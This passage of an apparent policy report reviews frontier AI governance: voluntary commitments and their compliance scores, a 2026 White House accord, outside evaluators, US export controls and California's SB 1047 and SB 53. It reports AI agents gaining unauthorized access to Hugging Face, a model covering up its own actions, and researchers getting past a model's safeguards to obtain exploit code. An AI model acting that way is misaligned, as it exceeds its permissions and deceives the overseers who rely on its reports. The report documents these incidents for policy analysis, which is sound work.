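| A criminal uses a model to hack a company | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Once the criminal acts |
| An agent hacks a company without instructions | Negligence and civil computer-access claims; criminal charges are doubtful | After the harm |
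| A disaster costs more than the developer owns | Negligence or product liability | After the harm, with only part of it paid |
| A developer releases a dangerous model without lying about it | Section 5, unfairness, if a court agrees that injury is likely | Before the harm in theory |

Defenders of existing law can fairly argue that liability also helps prevent harm, because companies take care to avoid paying damages later. That argument is good for most everyday harms, but much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or that nobody could trace to its model. Legislators most often propose frontier safety rules to address those catastrophic risks.

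## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

The largest AI developers have promised several times since 2023 to guard against the catastrophes that liability law handles badly. In July of that year, seven of them told the White House that they would test whether new models could help with biological weapons, protect the models from theft and publish what the models could do, although no statute required any of this.

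### Why governments and companies like promises

A government can get a promise much faster than a law. Sanger (2026) finds that the 2023 commitments and the September 2026 White House accord rested on the same reasoning, that federal rules could not keep pace with new models. Six companies signed the accord after a lunch. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until early 2026, called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". A government can also ask for more than it could order. Officials in 2023 probably could not have required OpenAI to reward outsiders for finding flaws in its models, but the company could promise to do so.

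Companies like voluntary commitments because these leave them free to experiment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company can try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. It also gets some public credit, and may hope that legislators will see less need for a statute.

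Because the commitments are voluntary, a company can decline to join, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check. Even a company that means to keep its promise may fail if the result depends on others. For example, a hidden mark that identifies AI-made pictures is of little use until other companies' software can read it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody cancelled the commitments when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so they formally remain in place.

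The document was only three pages long and left much unspecified. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any yet released. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it would apply to a small company's next model even if rivals already had better ones.

To check whether the companies had done what they said, Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the document's own words. One indicator is whether the company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Another is whether it empowers its trust and safety team. To get a yes on that one, the company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

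The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, and Apple came last with 13. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across companies.

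| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Attack models in tests (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |

The paper is inconsistent about the average score for weight security. Its introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but a results table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent, still the worst result.

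Red-teaming deserves more attention because it is the commitment that most directly tests whether a model is dangerous. Only seven companies documented tests by their own staff, and eight documented tests by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered every danger named in the commitment, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

### What a missing disclosure means

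A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, called for the companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could in principle have fully kept the other seven and scored zero on all of them.

This matters most for weight security. Publishing a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves, so some of the 11 companies that scored zero may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Others develop few models of their own and had little to protect. But secrecy can't fully explain the zeros, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score 67 percent.

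The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which can hide the sexual exploitation of children. Companies also got credit based on their own descriptions of what they do, which nobody checked from inside.

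The 53 percent is therefore best read as a measure of how much a careful outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents, 17 months after the first seven signed. Actual compliance could be higher or lower. But confirming only about half is a poor result for a promise meant to earn public trust. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's place in the industry, and require a public report after a set period, such as six months. They also suggest that other companies copy Anthropic's web page, which matched each of its commitments to what it had done.

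### Whether the promises changed anything

Even if every score were accurate, the study could not show that the commitments caused the companies' conduct, because it scored only companies that had signed and scored them only once. Finding an effect would require scoring companies before and after they signed, then comparing the change with that at similar companies that never signed, over the same period.

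The scores give some reason to doubt that the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off date, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. As in the chemical industry, the members' record partly reflects which companies chose to join. The AI companies with the most safety work to show seem to have signed first, whereas dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

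All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which a company would want to advertise anyway. None met the one for helping citizens understand the technology, and at most three could show a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. These results are roughly what one would expect if companies mainly did what suited them, but they are also consistent with companies keeping every promise and publishing only the flattering parts.

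### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had signed the White House commitments or were about to. The others included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and Elon Musk's xAI, so the agreement reached well beyond the United States.

Its central promise was to publish a safety framework. This is much easier to check than a promise to "protect children", because anyone can see whether the document exists. Counting the published frameworks would show who had kept the letter of the promise, but not whether the frameworks were any good.

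### The September 2026 accord

The White House accord applies the same idea to company management. It commits each signatory to four layers of controls and audits, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems.
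2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

According to an article in the National Law Review, the accord has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. The article adds that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how to test a model, whether anyone must publish the results, or what the board committee must do when it learns of a serious problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that for now they have no common auditor or testing method.

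A company could therefore satisfy the third layer by hiring an inexperienced auditor, showing it very little and keeping the audit report private. Even a good auditor would have a narrow task, because the second and third layers are checks on whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do.

Five of the six signatories had also signed in 2023, and xAI is the exception. The two agreements ask for quite different things.

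| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, by July 2024 | Six |
| Main content | Tests, security, research and public reports | Internal controls, with three layers of checks on them |
| Role for outsiders | Attack the models and report flaws | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Role for the board | None | An independent committee |
| Public reporting | On what models can do, their limits and their uses | None required |
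| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The accord is better on internal responsibility and worse on openness. Sanger also credits it with having companies embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but its text calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator. The embedded experts come from Amodei's essay of 12 September, which committed Anthropic to them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The accord also gives officials no part in the checking. In June, Trump had asked developers to let the government examine new models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes September's approach as an apparent move in the other direction.

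One argument for the accord is that its design is familiar. Banks and public companies already combine internal controls, independent testing and board oversight, because managers should not be the only judges of their own work. When a test finds a problem and a lot of money depends on a release, the committee gives the people who found the problem a way to reach directors. General duties like these may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Nearly every leading American developer signed, so a careful company has less reason to fear that its rivals will skip the same steps. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

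The United States tried a voluntary pledge in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write it, told Sanger that the drafters knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. He thinks the need for federal action is clearer now that models can do so much more. Sanger adds that many of the executives at the lunch were already taking the steps they agreed to, so the accord may have changed little. The text gives no company the right to inspect another, so Trump's description of the arrangement, "They're really going to be policing each other," is generous.

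The best argument for the accord may be that it could serve as a draft for legislation. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress could make all four layers legal duties and add the missing rules on auditors, publication and penalties. How useful the draft is will depend on what the companies do with it in the meantime.

### What the companies have done since

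Anthropic acted first. *An update on independent evaluators*, which it published on 15 October 2026, cited both Amodei's pledge and the accord and announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. This is sensible because a developer can't publish everything relevant to its safety, as some of it would help criminals or competitors, but an outsider can see the material and publish a conclusion.

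According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

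These are good terms for an arrangement that no law requires, and Anthropic did not offer them at first. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, because they worried about exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing a risk report's section on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

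OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners and examines the terms. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

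OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly do, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised on 12 September, a promise OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He hopes the pilot will lead to that access, and it may. Still, within nine weeks OpenAI had made a demanding promise, signed a weaker one and reported its progress against the weaker one, and no outsider had the standing to hold it to the first.

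The companies chose all these evaluators themselves, an arrangement that did so much damage in the Gujarat audits. METR's right to publish should limit the damage here, because a reviewer who can publicly complain about a redaction is harder to silence than one who can only resign.

The White House has since made the accord more precise. Its AI task force, which had adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), met the signatories on 3 December. CNA reports the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

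Outsiders will be able to tell for the first time when a company has missed a deadline, at least if the company discloses whom it has hired. Companies still decide what the minimum standards contain, and they still face no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Promises under pressure

A promise to stop work on a valuable model is a harder test of a frontier developer's commitment than hiring an auditor, which costs it very little. In 2026, two companies had to decide how much they valued that kind of restraint.

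Anthropic's earlier safety framework pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One defense of the change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. Rewriting a promise openly is also more honest than ignoring it. But the pledge existed to resist exactly this competitive pressure. Anthropic could remove it without anyone's approval, and an open change of policy gives the FTC little to call deceptive.

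In July, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. The incident tested OpenAI's safeguards more than its promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that by early August OpenAI had given details of how the agents coordinated, and also mentions reports of further hacks by agents. Sanger writes that by the companies' own accounting their layered early-warning systems had failed, and that they discovered virtually all such cases only afterwards.

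OpenAI had the highest score on the 2023 commitments. The Hugging Face attack doesn't discredit the scoring, because none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company can contain its own agents during a test, but it does show how quickly a list of promises can go out of date. A company can also keep every promise and still have a safeguard that doesn't work. A legal duty to have safeguards would have the same weakness unless somebody competent checked them, so the attack is a stronger argument for outside inspection than for just turning promises into law.

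According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents with its agents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Sanger had shown high levels of what the company calls deception, covering up its own actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems. Giving up a nearly finished model in such a competitive market must have been expensive.

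OpenAI's decision is the best evidence against the view that companies without a binding rule will always put speed first, but it is weaker evidence that promises restrain them. The FTC was already investigating, the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to everything OpenAI did, and a model that hides its actions from its own developer is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Any of these could have led to the same decision even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

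Anthropic withdrew a promise about dangers that had not yet appeared, while OpenAI acted on a danger that its own tests had just found. Two companies in one year are too few to establish a rule, and the contrast between them is not consistent, since Anthropic later gave METR better access than OpenAI gave anyone. Still, the difference suggests that developers can stop when they have direct evidence of a danger and it threatens their own business. An advance commitment has to work when the evidence is disputed, a rival is close behind and most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before it was tested under those conditions.

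## Government pressure without a published rule

In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline and OpenAI withheld a new one from most of its customers, in both cases because the US government wanted it. Neither "regulation" nor "deregulation" describes these cases well, because the government restrained the companies without a published general rule.

They may be examples of a de facto requirement, which no law imposes but companies treat as compulsory because refusing would harm them. Farmers often meet a big supermarket's packaging demands for this reason.

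### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), selects these models by their cyber capabilities. Officials would measure those capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered. A model that was unusually dangerous only because it could help people make biological weapons would not be covered.

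Under the order, developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help them select. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before its public release, though press accounts often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14.

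The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer covers only powers that someone might read into the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so an agency that could already demand a licence under some statute could still do so after 2 June. A third clause provides that the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

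### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

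At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

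The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to cut off all foreign nationals everywhere. The act also looks like a poor legal fit, since the only publicly known concern was about software flaws.

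Despite the disclaimer in the June order, the controls were a licence requirement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended them on 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

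FOX Business reported that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. But Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, keeping Fable from foreigners protected nobody against this technique. Anthropic is not neutral, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

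Public access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. The government got a developer to change a safeguard in less than three weeks, faster than any legislature could have. How much the change improved safety depends on whether the technique was dangerous.

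### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limited start and had been told who was taking part. OpenAI agreed because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks, but it said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

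Altman posted that the request was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI's own statement is milder. It refers to telling the government who the customers are, which is different from needing its approval. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch.

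This time the public record contains only a request, not a licence requirement. In Hart's terms, OpenAI may have been obliged to wait, but it had no obligation to. It may not even have been obliged, because its announcement also justified a "phased release" on the grounds that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The company may have wanted some delay anyway, although Altman's post suggests it did not want this one.

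### The framework that nobody published

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported that officials had gone through the framework with a larger group of companies that day and did not plan to publish it.

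Outsiders know about the framework through people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. A source told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether a foreign government could be one (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

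One reported term would be a real safeguard: during the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access. Developers often use their own models for months before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased one. Limits on internal use would address this danger, which a check just before release comes too late to prevent. But companies were to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, so most of the internal use might already have happened.

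Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt from the framework. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models because it depends on developers' cooperation. That is a fair reason to leave out Chinese developers, but American developers of open-weight models could volunteer as easily as anyone else. A check before release also matters more for open models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic switched Fable off within hours. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering including open-weight models.

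Nolan reports that some exempt developers worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", so the exemption may not work in these developers' favour.

### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version of this argument. The progressive think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when its developer may release it. On this view, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so the government no longer needs to threaten anyone. Two weeks after those controls, OpenAI did as officials asked.

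Much of the center's concern is about abuse. If outsiders cannot see who the trusted partners are, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. They could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's, or demand changes to what a model will say. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision. The center concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

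Free-market critics reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would probably be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. In *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute focuses less on licensing than on what a secret review could achieve. He asks how the review can reassure anyone else if only the companies know what officials tested. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim and still won approval would be liable for the damage. The developer probably would be, because American courts usually treat compliance with official standards as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. In October, Londoño warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction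 AI companies has few clear limits.

"Licensing" describes the Anthropic case accurately but overstates the rest. Under a licensing system, every covered product needs approval, and selling one without it is an offence. A developer that ignored the August framework would break no law. The evidence for a general de facto requirement is one order and one request, made within two weeks. Better evidence would be how officials responded if a developer declined a review and released a covered model anyway. The critics would be right about the framework if officials promptly sent an export-control letter, and wrong if they did nothing.

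### The administration's case

Officials had to act quickly, and making a regulation normally takes months. The letter went out three days after the launch of a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the workaround really had opened up Mythos's abilities, the Commerce Department would have struggled to defend waiting. The official who called the controls "a last resort" told Politico that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. In OpenAI's case, the administration reportedly believed that a staggered launch would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models.

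The controls were also limited to two Anthropic models for 18 days, and the company's other models stayed available. The White House says it works "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to Biden's "top-down" approach, and the framework relies on existing agencies. Using existing agencies is an advantage because a new licensing agency might outlast the danger that justified it. In May, before Trump signed the order, Londoño argued that a light-touch approach could still include action, as long as the government avoided rigid rules that would stifle a young technology.

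Urgency justifies acting before explaining, but a government should still explain itself afterward. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, within days of the second crash. It published the order with its reasons and applied it to every American operator of the aircraft. People with a substantial interest in such an order can ask a federal appeals court to review it.

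The limited scope is also a weakness if Anthropic's tests were right. An order that removes one model from the market but leaves eight others with the same ability greatly harms the model's developer and does little for security. Just Security points out that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no option but one-off private directives. Officials who want to avoid both a general rule and a serious incident will probably have to keep using them.

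### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have long recognized that officials can restrain people without issuing a formal order. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of those it found objectionable. It thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had the lists too. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued.

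In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the state argued that it had only given advice, which distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers. The Court looked at the commission's effect in practice and held that the commission had suppressed books without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

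The court returned to the problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately told Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The judges held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress its views. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider an official's wording and tone, her regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

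A developer in OpenAI's position would first have to show a threat. The two White House offices that reportedly raised the concerns do not license anything, but neither did the Rhode Island commission, and the Commerce Department had just shown what could follow a refusal. OpenAI, however, described only a request. The developer would also have to show that the pressure caused the delay. The government could counter with OpenAI's remark that its own uncertainty justified a phased release.

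The biggest obstacle is that both precedents protect speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects access to a commercial model, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if a model's output is speech, asking a company to delay a model because it might help hackers is quite different from trying to silence a gun group. A demand that a model stop criticising the president would be much easier to challenge.

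Because Anthropic received a formal directive, it would not need to prove that a request was really an order. It could argue that officials were retaliating against its views, as it has in its suit against the Pentagon. Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. To win on the export controls, Anthropic would need evidence of a similar motive, and officials could answer with the Amazon report. It also could not rely on the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies. That would leave mainly claims that the department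 had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

In practice, few developers would sue. The controls on Fable ended before most lawsuits would have reached a first hearing, and a developer needs officials' goodwill for its next launch. A developer that won might also get no compensation. When the Vullo case returned to the appeals court, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

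### What would turn pressure into a rule

| | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding directive | Request | Voluntary arrangement |
| Covers | Two models | One family of models | Closed models, by undefined criteria |
| Public source for its terms | Mainly the company's account | The company's account | Press reports |
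| A company that refused would face | Penalties under export law | Unknown | Unknown |

The directive to Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the framework all fall short of a binding safety rule. The directive was binding and may have reduced a risk. But with a rule, people know in advance how to act in a certain kind of case, and another developer could have read Anthropic's letter and still not known whether its own next model would get one. The request was at most a de facto requirement. It lasts only while developers believe that refusing would hurt them, and that belief may change with a new president or a news story. The framework is closer to a rule because it covers a whole class of models, but developers can decline it and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has departed from it.

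They still show that counting legal duties can miss much of what a government does. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, argues that the administration has rearranged AI regulation instead of removing it, by relying more on executive discretion than on public processes. The reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025 gave the government less power over any single model than the Commerce Department used that June evening.

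Publication would let other developers fix a fault before they received a letter, and let outsiders see whether officials treat competing developers the same way. Without it, companies have to navigate "personalities and broader politics as much as policy", according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. The Commerce Department explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the Atlantic Council notes, but it negotiated Anthropic's terms in private.

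Stated criteria would have made the June dispute easier to settle. The Atlantic Council wants them to define which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a fixable bug from an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Some test details could stay classified. The voluntary accord of September supplied no such criteria. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

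- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find it

On the first point, Amazon's technique would score low if weaker models could do the same work, and high if it gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed, but a third party could have tested what they disagreed about. Officials should not just adopt the companies' scale, since companies have an interest in a high bar for intervention.

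Court review would force officials to have reasons they could defend. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends a widely used model, and to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable order, but the written finding would have given a judge something to examine. The proposed standard is too strict, though, because it would make officials wait until an attack was under way. A standard of serious and imminent harm, closer to the one in H.R. 9925, would let them act earlier.

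Formal rules of this kind could also discourage disclosure, because developers have a reason to tell their evaluators less if anything they say can lead to a suspension. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. The government learned of the flaw in Fable from Amazon's research, and it will need companies to keep looking for such flaws and reporting them.

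## State laws on frontier developers in the United States

In 2026, federal officials dealt with frontier developers by letter and private briefing, but California already had a statute that applied to the same companies. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws.

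These laws build on promises that the companies had already made. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that the major developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but adds that not all of them report enough to protect the public. The bill requires developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, California had come close to adopting a much stricter law. SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, passed both houses in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an outside audit every year.

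The most important clause would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. If a violation caused harm or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

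SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. A developer whose tests reveal a serious danger may release the model anyway if its own framework allows that and it reports the results honestly.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

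Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later and which has the same 10^26 threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. The best defence of his position is that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish rather than a ban. That is a reason to prefer the lighter duty, but it doesn't make the threshold better at identifying dangerous models.

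### Whom SB 53 covers

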